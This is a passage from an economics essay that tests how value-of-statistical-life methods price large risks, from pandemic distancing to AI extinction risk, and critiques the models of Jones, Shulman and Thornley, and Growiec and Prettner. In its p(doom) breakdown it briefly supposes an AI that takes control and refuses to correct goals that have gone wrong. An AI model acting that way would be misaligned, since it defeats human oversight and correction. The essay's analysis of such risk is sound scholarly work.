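By the working test, the person with $60,000 who has just paid to remove a 1 in 100 risk now values further reductions at only $1.89 million per unit of risk, so a is $1.89 million. An extra dollar of wealth would have raised the payment by 81 cents, so m is 0.81. The remaining term, b, is close to zero. Dividing $1.89 million by 1 − m, which is 0.19, gives about $10 million, the person's original VSL.

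Herrera-Araujo and colleagues knew of no survey that included all the questions this method needs, so they tested it on simulated answers. They generated 1,000 data sets, each with 5,000 synthetic people whose answers followed the model apart from random error. When the risk reductions were large, the usual calculation underestimated the true VSL by 37 per cent at a relative risk aversion of 1 and by 30 per cent at 0.6. The corrected calculation recovered the true value in both cases.

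This confirms that the correction works for people who behave as the model assumes, but it is not evidence that real people do. If respondents refused to spend more than a fixed share of their income on safety, a and b would both be zero for large reductions, and the formula would give a VSL of zero. A real survey could therefore test the model by checking whether large and small reductions lead to the same VSL. It would also have to ask for a sizeable part of people's income in a way they found believable.

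### Choosing between a cure and solvency

Hammitt describes one survey that asked people about large risks. Mark Shrime and colleagues (2018) asked 2,359 Americans to imagine that they had a fatal disease and to choose between pairs of treatments. Each treatment had a stated chance of curing them and of leaving them solvent. The two chances varied independently among 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90 per cent.

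On average, respondents valued a gain in the chance of cure five times as much as an equal gain in the chance of solvency. But their valuations varied widely, and a statistical model sorted them into five groups.

| Share of respondents | What they preferred |
|---|---|
| 31% | Cared about cure and were indifferent to solvency |
| 28% | Valued cure 4.7 times as much as solvency |
| 21% | Valued cure 2.1 times as much as solvency |
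| 11% | Valued solvency 1.9 times as much as cure, but preferred either one alone to having both |
| 9% | Cared about solvency and were indifferent to cure |

The preferences of the 11 per cent make no sense, which suggests that some respondents misunderstood the task or answered carelessly.

Hammitt cites the survey as a sign that people will sacrifice a great deal for health, but it also suggests a limit. At a ratio of five to one, the average respondent would accept certain bankruptcy only if it raised the chance of cure by at least 20 percentage points. His formula predicts that a person with even odds of survival would pay almost all of their $60,000 to raise those odds by one percentage point. If losing that money is about as bad as going bankrupt, the survey and the formula differ by a factor of 20.

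The comparison is rough because the smallest gain in the survey was 15 percentage points, and the ratio might be different for a gain of one. Bankruptcy is also not a sum of money, since it can damage a person's credit for years but cancels debts. Even so, only the 31 per cent who were indifferent to solvency clearly behaved as the formula predicts.

Medical spending seems to offer stronger evidence, because it involves real money. Hammitt cites a finding that medical spending contributed to more than 60 per cent of personal bankruptcies in the United States. Other researchers have argued that medical bankruptcies are uncommon. Himmelstein, Woolhandler and Warren (2018), who had worked on the original studies, replied in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* that these critics had missed many medical causes.

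Even if the higher figure is right, it is weak evidence of what people are willing to pay. Patients often learn the price only after treatment, and many lose income because they are too ill to work. A family ruined by medical bills did not necessarily agree beforehand to give up everything for a stated improvement in the patient's odds.

### What a person would pay at gunpoint

In *Valuing Life as an Asset, as a Statistic and at Gunpoint*, Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour (2022) estimate the gunpoint value, which is the most a person would pay to survive otherwise certain death, the largest possible risk reduction. They use a model of how people spend, save, insure themselves and look after their health. They fitted it to the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American households. The model also gives a VSL and a lost-earnings value, which is the present value of a person's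 future income minus the cost of maintaining their health.

| Measure | 2018 working paper | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| VSL | $8.35 million | $4.98 million |
| Lost-earnings value | $421,000 | $300,000 |
| Gunpoint value | $447,000 | $251,000 |
| VSL divided by gunpoint value | 19 | 20 |

The published VSL is 40 per cent below the earlier one, but the ratio in the last row hardly changed. In this model the ratio depends on the share of an extra dollar of wealth that a household spends in a year. Hugonnier and colleagues put that share at 5.36 per cent in the working paper, and one divided by 0.0536 is about 19.

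The gunpoint value is close to the lost-earnings value because most people's main asset is their future income. A person at gunpoint would give up all their savings and future earnings except what they need to survive. The VSL is far larger because it extends the price people put on a tiny risk of death to certain death.

In terms of the working test, the gunpoint value is an estimate of w0, the most a person could spend on survival. At $251,000, it lies between the $60,000 and the $2 million used earlier. With this w0 and a VSL of $4.98 million, removing a 1 in 100 risk would be worth about $45,000. That is close to Hammitt's $48,600, but it is 18 per cent of the person's resources, compared with 81 per cent in Hammitt's case. The comparison is only approximate, because Hugonnier and colleagues study lasting changes in the death rate rather than a risk in a single year.

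Nobody paid any of these amounts. They combine household data on spending and insurance with the model's assumptions, including that a person could turn all future earnings into cash for the robber. The model also leaves out bequests, although a parent might hold some money back from the robber for their children to inherit.

### The pandemic as a test on a whole population

In the spring of 2020, Greenstone and Nigam (2020), in *Does Social Distancing Matter?*, projected that three to four months of moderate distancing would save 1.7 million American lives by 1 October. They valued this nationwide reduction in risk at $8 trillion, or about $60,000 per household, roughly the median household's annual income.

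That is about $4.7 million for each life saved, half the usual VSL, because Greenstone and Nigam used lower values for older people. It is uncertain how much lower those values should be. Hammitt finds that the VSL at age 40 is between 2 and 12 times the VSL at age 75 in theoretical models, and 1.3 to 2.2 times in surveys. Even with the adjustment, about 90 per cent of the benefit went to people aged 50 or over. According to ProMarket, less than 40 per cent went to people over 70.

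Thunström, Newbold and colleagues (2020), in *The Benefits and Costs of Using Social Distancing to Flatten the Curve*, used a value of statistical life of $10 million for everyone. They assumed that distancing would reduce contacts by 38 per cent, which was enough in their model to keep hospitals from being overwhelmed and to cut deaths from 2.18 million to 0.94 million. They valued that reduction at $12.4 trillion and the lost output over thirty years at $7.2 trillion, which left a net benefit of $5.2 trillion.

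Their conclusion depends on the VSL, since the benefit equals the cost at about $5.8 million per life. At Greenstone and Nigam's average of $4.7 million, distancing would have cost more than its benefit. Their conclusion also depends on the linear price, which comes to about $37,600 per person. If people could pay only out of one year's income of $60,000, the formula would reduce the total benefit to $9.2 trillion at an elasticity of one. At an elasticity of three, it would reduce the benefit to $6.6 trillion, which is less than the cost. But the cost was spread over thirty years, so people could have paid it out of many years' income, and the linear price would then be nearly right.

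Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, allowed for the falling rate from the start. They estimated that society should be willing to give up 41 per cent of one year's consumption to avoid all the deaths if the virus would kill 0.81 per cent of the population, and 28 per cent if it would kill 0.44 per cent. An earlier version, which Hammitt cites, gave somewhat lower shares.

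For 330 million people consuming an average of about $40,000 a year, those shares come to $5.4 trillion and $3.7 trillion, or about $2.0 million and $2.5 million for each death avoided. The amount per death avoided falls as the risk reduction grows, as the model predicts. Hammitt's formula reproduces both shares with an elasticity of two and a VSL of 87 times annual consumption, or about $3.5 million.

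The lower VSL matters more here than the falling rate. At $10 million per life, the linear price of removing a 0.44 per cent risk is 110 per cent of a year's consumption. At $3.5 million it is 38 per cent, and allowing for the falling rate lowers it to 28 per cent.

The virus also threatened people unevenly, which an average risk doesn't show. Hammitt notes that if all 2.2 million projected deaths were among Americans aged 65 and over, their average risk would be 2 in 100. He assumes about 100 million people in that group, but the 2020 census counted about 56 million, so the risk would be nearly 4 in 100. At a VSL of $10 million, the linear price of preventing those deaths is $22 trillion however the risk is distributed. By the working test, if each person has $60,000, the whole population would pay about $13 trillion to prevent the deaths if everyone shared the risk equally. If only the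 older group were at risk, its members would pay about $3.4 trillion, because each of them would run out of money.

### Why lost output is weak evidence

All these estimates are of what people should have been willing to pay. They can be cautiously compared with what the country actually gave up. Revised official figures show that American output fell by about 2 per cent in 2020. Forecasters had expected it to grow by about 2 per cent, so the shortfall was about 4 per cent of output, or $0.9 trillion. Jones later used a figure of this size as a yardstick for spending on AI risk.

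Dividing $0.9 trillion by Greenstone and Nigam's 1.7 million lives gives about $500,000 per life, a twentieth of the usual VSL. But much of the lost output was not a payment for safety. A deadly epidemic damages an economy even without lockdowns, because workers fall ill and customers stay away. Thunström and colleagues assumed that output would fall by 6.2 per cent in 2020 with distancing and by 2.0 per cent without it. On those assumptions, nearly half of the first year's loss, measured against the growth they expected in a normal year, would have happened without distancing.

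People may also be willing to pay more for something than it costs. Someone who buys a smoke alarm for $20 might have paid $200. If distancing cost 4 per cent of output and people accepted it willingly, they were willing to pay at least 4 per cent, and might have been willing to pay 40.

Many of those who bore the cost did not choose it. Restaurant workers lost their jobs under government orders, while most of the reduction in risk went to older people. Governments also borrowed to support household incomes, so families felt a smaller loss than the fall in output suggests. Output excludes other sacrifices, such as lost schooling and months of isolation. These errors bias the estimate in different directions, so lost output cannot confirm or refute the model's predictions.

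The pandemic is the closest of these cases to an extinction risk, because it threatened a whole population at once. Yet even in the worst projections, more than 99 in 100 Americans would have survived. The survivors could inherit from the dead, rebuild businesses and repay what the government had borrowed. Shrime's respondents also imagined dying in a world that would carry on without them. No study here can show whether people would pay more to prevent their own deaths if their children and everyone else would die too, or how much humanity could raise without outside help.

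### Fixed budgets or exhausted means

Hammitt offers two explanations for the gap between the formula's predictions and what seems plausible. One is that people mentally divide their money into separate budgets and are reluctant to move money between them. He cites a 1998 study by Jane Beattie and colleagues, who suggested that many survey respondents name a sum that "would not seriously disrupt their normal expenditure and savings patterns". If people spend at most a fifth of their income on safety, each 1 per cent of income they pay uses up 5 per cent of that budget, and the VSL falls five times as fast as the usual elasticity implies.

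The other explanation is that the model is right, and people facing a 1 in 100 or 1 in 10 risk of death would spend nearly everything they have to avoid it. Money would be of little use to them if they died, so only their wealth would limit what they paid.

The next table applies the working test to a person with $60,000 and a VSL of $10 million. In the last column, the person will spend at most $12,000 on safety, and their VSL stays proportional to what is left of that sum.

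| Risk reduction | Payment if all $60,000 is available | Payment if only $12,000 is available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $992 | $960 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $9,210 | $6,790 |
| 1 in 100 | $48,700 | $12,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $60,000 | $12,000 |

At a risk of 1 in 10,000, about the highest in most wage studies, the payments under the two explanations differ by only 3 per cent. The evidence behind the VSL therefore cannot show which explanation is right, although the payments differ by a factor of four or five for the largest risks.

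A fixed budget plausibly explains how people answer a survey about road safety or clean air. It is less plausible for someone who has just learned that they may die this year. When Shrime's respondents imagined having a fatal disease, 31 per cent were ready to ignore solvency altogether. But most respondents did care about solvency, so the assumption that people would spend everything they can doesn't describe everyone either.

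Humanity would pay up to $111 trillion to remove a one-in-ten risk of extinction if it could spend a whole year's output, but about $22 trillion if people everywhere spent no more than a fifth of their income. There is too little evidence to rule out either figure, so an analyst who prices a risk of that size should give both.

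## Pricing a reduction in extinction risk from AI

Economists and philosophers have begun to use the VSL to estimate how much a country should spend to make AI less likely to kill everyone. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts with a linear price, multiplying the VSL by the reduction in risk. At a VSL of $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's output per person (about $85,000).

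The longer people have to pay, the less the linear price overstates what they would give up. By the working test, with an elasticity of one, people would give up about $58,800 if they could pay only out of one year's output, and about $94,300 if they could pay out of ten years' output. In the ten-year case, the linear price of $100,000 would be only 6 per cent too high. Jones spreads the payment over the years before the danger arrives, and suggests that 5 per cent of output a year for two decades could be justified. The draft of March 2025 placed the danger in "the next decade", and the published chapter changed this to "the next decade or two". Spread over a single decade, $100,000 comes to about 12 per cent of output a year.

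These sums are the value of removing the whole risk. A budget also depends on how much spending can reduce the risk, so Jones modeled that effect. The equations and results below come from the draft.

### Spending now against a one-off risk

In the model, a person with income y spends x on safety and consumes the rest. At the end of a period of T years, AI either kills everyone or does not, and the danger never returns. The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

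u(y − x) + [1 − δ(x)]·β·V

Here δ(x) is the extinction risk that remains after spending x, V is the utility of the rest of the person's life if everyone survives, and β discounts that utility because it lies in the future. Spending is at its best level when one more dollar costs as much utility as it brings:

u′(y − x) = −δ′(x)·β·V

The left-hand side is the value of the dollar to the person who gives it up, which rises as spending grows. The right-hand side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of surviving.

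Jones assumes that spending lowers the risk along a curve that flattens out:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)·δ0 + φ·δ0·e^(−αx)

The risk without any spending is δ0, and φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove. How fast spending works depends on α. Jones sets α using ξ, the share of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent an entire year's output on safety.

His baseline assumes a 1 per cent risk, a ten-year period and a relative risk aversion of 2, and sets both φ and ξ to one-half. Half of the risk is therefore removable, and spending a year's output would halve that part, reducing the total risk from 1 to 0.75 per cent. Spending a second year's output would reduce it to 0.625 per cent.

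Jones puts the value of an average American's remaining life at $10 million, or about 180 times annual consumption of $56,000. If the danger arrives in ten years, a 40-year-old who now has forty years to live will have thirty left. Adjusting for the shorter remaining life and discounting at 1 per cent a year reduces the multiple to about 122.

For small amounts of spending, the best share of output, s, is roughly:

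s ≈ φ·δ0·(value of life in years of consumption) − 1/(ξT)

The first term is the linear price of the removable risk, 0.5 × 0.01 × 122, or about 0.6. The second term, 1/(0.5 × 10), or 0.2, allows for the limited effect of spending. Subtracting the second from the first gives a recommended spending level of 40 per cent of output every year for ten years. Jones points out that the approximation is invalid for a share this large, and his full solution is 15.8 per cent.

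The approximation understates how quickly the returns to safety spending fall, and it ignores the rising value of the money that people have left. The third column below shows the results of solving the equation with the value of money held constant, which separates the two errors.

| Risk without spending | Approximation | With returns that fall fully | Full solution, with money also growing more valuable |
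|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 40% | 20.8% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 100% | 30.8% | 23.2% |

The approximation is close to the full solution at the lowest risk, but at the highest it implies that people should spend everything they earn, while the full solution rises only to 23.2 per cent. In the baseline, the approximation and the full solution differ by 24 percentage points. Falling returns account for 19 of these, and the rising value of money, which makes the VSL fall for large risk reductions, accounts for the other five. With a relative risk aversion of 2, someone who gives up 15.8 per cent of consumption values the next dollar 41 per cent more than before.

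### Ten years of spending charged as one

The 15.8 per cent figure is too high. Spending that share for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of consumption, or about $88,000 a person, to reduce extinction risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. Multiplying that reduction by a VSL of $10 million gives a linear price of about $33,000, or about $23,000 after Jones's adjustments for age and discounting. Willingness to pay for a risk reduction never exceeds the linear price in this kind of model, so nobody should pay $88,000 for this one.

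The error seems to come from mixing years and decades. The draft measures the value of life in years of consumption, but it compares the effect of ten years of spending with the cost of one year. In consistent units, the rest of a life is worth about 12 decades of consumption, but the draft in effect uses 122 decades.

The definition of ξ leads to the same conclusion without the equations. If spending a whole year's output removes a quarter of a percentage point of risk, each person gets at most $25,000 worth of safety, at a cost of at least $56,000. On the baseline assumptions, even the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is nothing.

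The correction is easy to apply because the risk and the value of life enter the equation only as a product, so dividing the value of life by ten has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The percentages in the last column of the table are therefore right for risks of 5, 10 and 20 per cent. Below a risk of about 2.4 per cent, optimal spending in the corrected model is zero unless spending reduces the risk more effectively than Jones assumes.

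This only partly weakens Jones's argument, because he chose 1 per cent as a conservative benchmark. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. A reader who accepts those estimates and Jones's other inputs can still justify spending 8.3 or 15.8 per cent of output a year. The abstract of the published chapter uses the same $100,000 figure to support the claim that a 1 per cent risk is enough, but that claim depends on a more optimistic view of what safety spending can do.

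### How much risk a dollar removes

Because his inputs were uncertain, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2 per cent, the removable share from 0 to 1, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million and the period from 5 to 20 years. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of output a year. It was at least 1 per cent in 65.1 per cent of the runs and zero in 33.1 per cent. When he raised the upper limit on the initial risk to 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent and the share of runs with zero optimal spending fell to 12.8 per cent.

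The simulations have the same problem with units. A rough recalculation with the first set of ranges suggests that the best amount to spend would be zero in more than four-fifths of the runs. The next table shows Jones's published results when he changed one input at a time. Each of these results holds in the corrected model if the period is ten years and the risk is 10 per cent.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of output a year |
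|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| Money can remove four-fifths of the risk | 20.8% |
| A year's output removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's output removes four-fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% |
| Value of life of $15 million | 20.2% |

The share of the risk that spending can remove has the largest effect on the budget. More effective spending can raise the budget, but it can also lower it, because a country that gets most of the benefit from its first few years of spending has less reason to continue. Halving the value of life has the same effect as halving the risk.

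The VSL rests on wage studies, but no comparable evidence exists for the two inputs that describe what safety spending achieves. Jones treats every value of the removable share from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, which fairly reflects how little is known about it. The 8.1 per cent average depends on this assumption as much as on the VSL.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) made the same point about Jones's paper. The commenter asked how much risk reduction a dollar buys, and noted that many people in AI safety accuse one another of making the danger worse. Jones's formula assumes that spending may have no effect but can't increase the risk. That assumption is wrong if some safety research also makes AI systems more powerful, and a large budget spent quickly could then raise the risk.

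Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who discussed the paper at a conference, doubted that safety spending can be separated from AI development. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, he notes that most proposals for reducing the risk would also change how companies develop AI. He put all American investment in AI at about 1 per cent of output at the time, so a safety budget of 8 or 16 per cent would have been many times larger than that investment. Some of the most effective measures, such as delaying a dangerous system, might also require little money but a lot of time, and the model cannot represent a delay.

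### A small reduction at the official rate

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley ask whether the benefits of a list of measures exceed their stated cost, as an agency would for a road safety rule. They do not try to work out the best budget. The paper covers nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI. It defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, so its price covers many disasters that would leave survivors.

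They estimate that the whole list would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and cut the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a world population of just under 9 billion, an average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least five-ninths. The list would therefore reduce the average American's risk of dying in one by about 0.055 percentage points, or 5.5 in 10,000.

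The rest of the calculation uses a linear price:

- Across 330 million Americans, the reduction saves an expected 181,500 lives.
- At $7 million each, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If all the benefits arrive after ten years, discounting at 7 per cent a year reduces this to $646 billion.

The benefits exceed the cost by about 60 per cent. Shulman and Thornley consider a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points more likely than one of 0.1. With the larger reduction, the department's central VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

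The linear price is sound here. At $7 million per statistical life, the reduction is worth about $3,850 to each American before discounting, or 6 per cent of a $60,000 income. By the working test, the linear price is about 3 per cent too high even if people pay it all in one year. The larger reduction has a linear price of more than half a year's income, but people would pay for it over a decade, so the error is again about 3 per cent.

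The weak point is the estimated 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley imagine an enormous set of worlds that differ in everything people are uncertain about, in proportion to the evidence. They claim that the measures would prevent a global catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of these worlds. They call that a low bar, and it may be, but the estimate is a judgement about plausibility, not a measurement.

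In Jones's baseline, $400 billion is a little over 1 per cent of a year's American output and would lower the extinction risk by about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley therefore assume that each dollar removes at least twenty times as much risk as Jones assumes, and more likely a hundred times as much. Part of the gap arises because their measures address three dangers, some with well-understood remedies. Still, if the first dollars spent on AI safety were even a few times as effective as Jones assumes, his corrected model would support some spending at an extinction risk of 1 per cent.

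Most of the money on their list would go to preventing pandemics. One project, a network to monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, would cost $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run. AI safety and governance would receive up to $10 billion over the decade. On the more cautious set of assumptions, that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Readers can judge whether a reduction of that size is plausible without estimating the total risk from AI.

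### Removing a 10 per cent risk

The highest prices come from *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025, revised April 2026), whose title uses a common shorthand for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Growiec and Prettner ask what share of consumption humanity would give up, every year and for ever, to remove the risk that an AI that has taken control of the economy turns out to have the wrong goals. People would give up at least 69 per cent to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. They would give up 87.5 per cent in the paper's central case, which assumes growth of 30 per cent a year and a discount rate of 3 per cent.

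They use logarithmic utility for these results, and the formula behind them is short. If consumption starts at C and grows at a rate g, and the discount rate is ρ (the Greek letter rho), lifetime utility is ln(C)/ρ + g/ρ². A risk p of immediate extinction destroys a fraction p of that utility. Giving up a share k of consumption for ever costs −ln(1 − k)/ρ. Setting the two losses equal gives:

k = 1 − e^(−p·[ln(C) + g/ρ])

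Growiec and Prettner's formula has the same form as the working test. Its exponent is the linear price as a share of consumption, which for a 10 per cent risk is 118 per cent in their lowest case and 208 per cent in their central case. They avoid the linear price because their formula lets the value of money rise as people pay.

The shares are so large partly because growth will make people rich. At 30 per cent a year, someone who gives up seven-eighths of their consumption returns to today's level in about seven years and then keeps getting richer. The 87.5 per cent figure depends on that future wealth, so it does not imply that people could live on an eighth of their current consumption while AI is still under development, when safety research would need the money.

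The model's value of life is also higher than the VSL supports. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption instead of fitting their utility function to the VSL, and their tables imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With logarithmic utility, a year of life is then worth 10.8 years of consumption, compared with about six in Jones's earlier work on AI and growth. Using six lowers the payment from 69 to 50 per cent in the lowest case and from 87.5 to 80 per cent in the central one, which are still very high prices.

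The mismatch is far larger at higher risk aversion. At a relative risk aversion of 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner regard as realistic, their function makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, some 70 times what the VSL implies. This is why they conclude that humanity should refuse an AI that brings 30 per cent growth if the risk of immediate extinction is above 0.28 per cent (one passage misprints this as 0.0028 per cent). Moving the function's zero point to match the VSL raises the acceptable risk to about 16 per cent. A reader could accept the 0.28 per cent limit on other grounds, but it is inconsistent with official values of life.

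Growiec and Prettner also consider later disasters. They calculate that people would pay 92 per cent of consumption every year to avoid certain extinction a century after an AI takeover. To avoid a 1 per cent risk of immediate extinction followed by another 1 per cent risk fifty years later, people would pay at least 12 per cent.

They conclude from these figures that the world spends far too little on AI safety, citing an estimate that it spent around $50 million in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The gap is enormous, but willingness to pay to remove a whole risk is only an upper limit on what people should spend. Their model has no equivalent of Jones's curve, so it cannot be used to estimate how much of the risk even the first billion dollars would remove.

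### Whether the money would save more lives elsewhere

A common objection to spending on catastrophic risk is that the money could save more lives elsewhere. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, spending $400 billion saves 181,500 American lives, or one for every $2.2 million. If people everywhere are counted, cutting the chance of losing 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves an expected 5 million lives, at $80,000 each. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that some malaria charities save a life for roughly $5,000.

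Shulman and Thornley compare their measures with other American safety policies. Transport and environmental rules routinely pass a cost-benefit test at several million dollars per life saved, so a measure that saves a life for $2.2 million is a good purchase by that standard. Medical standards are stricter. At $100,000 per year of healthy life, Shulman and Thornley value the benefits at $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At $50,000, a threshold health researchers often cite, the measures as a whole would fail, although the cheaper ones might pass.

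The two comparisons apply to different decisions, because an American cannot lower their own risk of death by buying bed nets for someone in Malawi. The objection is stronger against anyone who wants to do as much good as possible with a fixed sum. Passing a cost-benefit test at the American value of a statistical life is a low standard for them, and they would have to show that AI safety saves lives for thousands of dollars each.

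### Estimates of the risk

No one has observed an extinction caused by AI, so every probability in these calculations is a judgement. Growiec and Prettner list published estimates that run from less than 0.01 per cent, by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to more than 95 per cent, by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. They break the probability into steps. An AI able to do all human work has to arrive (p1), it has to take control (p2), and it must either have harmful goals from the start (p3) or have good goals that later go wrong and that it refuses to correct (p4):

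p(doom) = p1·p2·p3 + p1·p2·(1 − p3)·p4

Setting every step at 50 per cent gives a total of 19 per cent. Setting the first at 20 per cent and the other three at 10 per cent gives 0.38 per cent. Neither set of inputs is obviously unreasonable, but the results differ by a factor of 50, far more than the disagreement about the VSL.

Surveys do not settle how large the risk is. Lashkari lists several biases that could affect the survey Jones relies on, including overconfidence and the wording of the questions. He also quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who objected that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people already worried about extinction. Shulman and Thornley, who use an earlier survey of the same kind, concede that machine learning researchers have given very different answers to slightly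 reworded questions.

They reply that the estimates do not have to be accurate, because it is often enough for the risk to exceed some low value. This is true of their own calculation, which multiplies the VSL by the reduction in risk. The total risk matters there only because the reduction cannot exceed it. But the reply does not hold for Jones's corrected model, in which spending goes from none to heavy as the risk rises from 2 to 5 per cent.

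Lashkari suggests allowing for ambiguity aversion, a dislike of gambles whose odds are unknown. An ambiguity-averse government would plan for the highest probability of extinction it considered plausible. If only that probability is uncertain, the government would spend more. But the effect of the spending is uncertain too, and a government that also assumed the worst about that would spend less, or nothing. Ambiguity aversion therefore does not clearly favour a larger budget.

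### Future people and the survival of the species

The main results above all leave out people who have not been born. Those who think extinction would be terrible mainly because it would prevent trillions of future lives regard such prices as far too low. Jones made a modest allowance for future people by adding as many as are alive today and valuing each of their lives at twice that of a middle-aged American, because those lives have not yet begun. This triples the value of survival and raises optimal spending from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of output.

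Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave out future people. They argue that a government giving full weight to every possible future life would have to impose extreme costs on the living for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would reject this. They calculate that about 80 per cent of the years of American life their measures would save belong to people already alive, so the measures pass a cost-benefit test on those benefits alone. They also expect the most promising ways of protecting future generations to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, which would leave little for a more demanding policy to add. That last claim depends on steeply falling returns to spending, for which they offer reasons and hypothetical examples but no measurements.

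They would still take future people into account through the preferences of people alive today. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year to improve humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges, where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. The VSL does not include this concern, so an analyst can add it without double-counting.

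Lashkari questions whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual, as these models assume. Growiec and Prettner give an evolutionary reason to doubt it. When risks strike people separately, some survive and have children, so a species can persist even if its members take chances with their own lives, whereas a gamble that kills everyone at once would end it. They cite Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson, who found that evolution should make people more averse to shared risks than to private risks of the same size. If people feel that way, a VSL estimated from workplace accidents is too low for extinction, though no one has measured by how much.

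### How the calculations reach governments

American presidents since Ronald Reagan have required agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations, and courts have struck down rules that ignored them. Shulman and Thornley see this as an opportunity, because the government would only have to apply a method it already uses to a neglected subject. They use the discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent from the 2003 version of Circular A-4, which is in force again.

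The requirement covers regulations, however, and most of the measures on their list are spending programmes, which Congress can approve or reject without meeting it. The requirement would apply to a rule that made AI companies test their systems for dangerous abilities. The agency responsible would then have to estimate how much the tests lowered the risk, and none of these studies can provide that number.

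Some of the figures have already changed in the retelling. In *I think we will be ok*, an account of the debate over Jones's paper, the economist Gans reports both that people should be willing to pay $100 billion to reduce the risk significantly and that the country should probably spend 5 per cent of its output. For the United States, the second figure is more than $1.4 trillion a year, fourteen times the first.

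## What the price can and cannot decide about AI

Economists price extinction risk for a particular decision, and the figure can mislead when applied to a different one. A government that funds safety research needs to know how much people would pay to remove a small risk, whereas a company that releases a dangerous system should know how much people would demand to bear one.

### Funding a small reduction in the risk

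Suppose a research programme would lower the probability that AI kills all 330 million Americans by one in a million. At a VSL of $10 million, each American would pay $10 for this, or $3.3 billion together. The linear price works well here because, for someone with $60,000, the working test lowers the $10 payment by less than a tenth of a cent. The programme is worth funding if it removes that much risk and costs less than $3.3 billion.

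The figure is $2.2 billion with HHS's low estimate of the VSL and $7.1 billion with its high estimate. The choice of VSL therefore matters for a programme that costs $5 billion, but not for one that costs $500 million.

The total risk from AI barely affects this price. Because of the dead-anyway effect, people who faced an extra 10 per cent chance of dying this year would pay at most about a ninth more for the same small reduction in risk.

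The working test allows a linear price for reductions in risk of up to 6 in 10,000, even if people pay out of one year's income. A reduction of that size is worth about $2 trillion to the country, far more than anyone has proposed to spend on a single safety programme.

### Deploying a system that adds risk

In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil, a law professor at Touro University, describes a company with a 50 per cent chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. He says this bet is good for the company but bad for the world.

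The company's expected gain is $50 billion. For such a small risk, people would demand compensation almost equal to the linear price. If every life has a VSL of $10 million, the company would owe each of 8.2 billion people $10, or $82 billion in all, which is more than it expects to gain. If the VSL is proportional to income, the total is about $13 billion, so the company could compensate everyone and expect to keep $37 billion. Weil's verdict therefore needs a further premise, either that every life has the same money value or that the loss includes future generations, which he does mention.

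A project passes a cost-benefit test if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they ever do, so the company doesn't have to pay anybody even if its bet passes. Some people think a risk is justified when the expected benefits to everyone are large enough, even without compensation. Drivers and power stations already impose small risks on strangers who never agreed to them, and a rule that required everyone's consent would stop almost everything. Delay can also lead to deaths, if the system would have helped doctors cure diseases.

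The argument is strongest when each person's expected gain is greater than the compensation they would demand. This is much harder to achieve than a large total gain, especially if the owners of AI companies receive most of the new wealth. If the risk is large enough, it may be impossible.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, list the consent of the people affected among the standards that organisations use to decide whether a risk is acceptable. They note that each standard reflects an ethical view that its users rarely state. A limit on the probability of harm mostly reflects concern for total welfare, while a consent rule gives more weight to individual rights. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set such limits. But only about 4 per cent of the people exposed to an extinction risk live in the United States, so an American regulator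 could represent very few of them.

How a company divides up its decisions also affects the price. Suppose it releases 100 systems in a year and each adds a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. A person with $60,000, a VSL of $10 million and an elasticity of one would demand $1,008 for each release considered separately, or $100,800 in total. For the combined risk of 1 in 100, they would demand about $260,000. At an elasticity of three, no sum would compensate them for the combined risk from the thirtieth release onwards.

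Rival companies make it harder to say how much risk a release adds. If a competitor is about to release a similar system, a company can claim that its own adds almost no risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then act recklessly, partly because it expects the others to.

### Charging a developer for the risk

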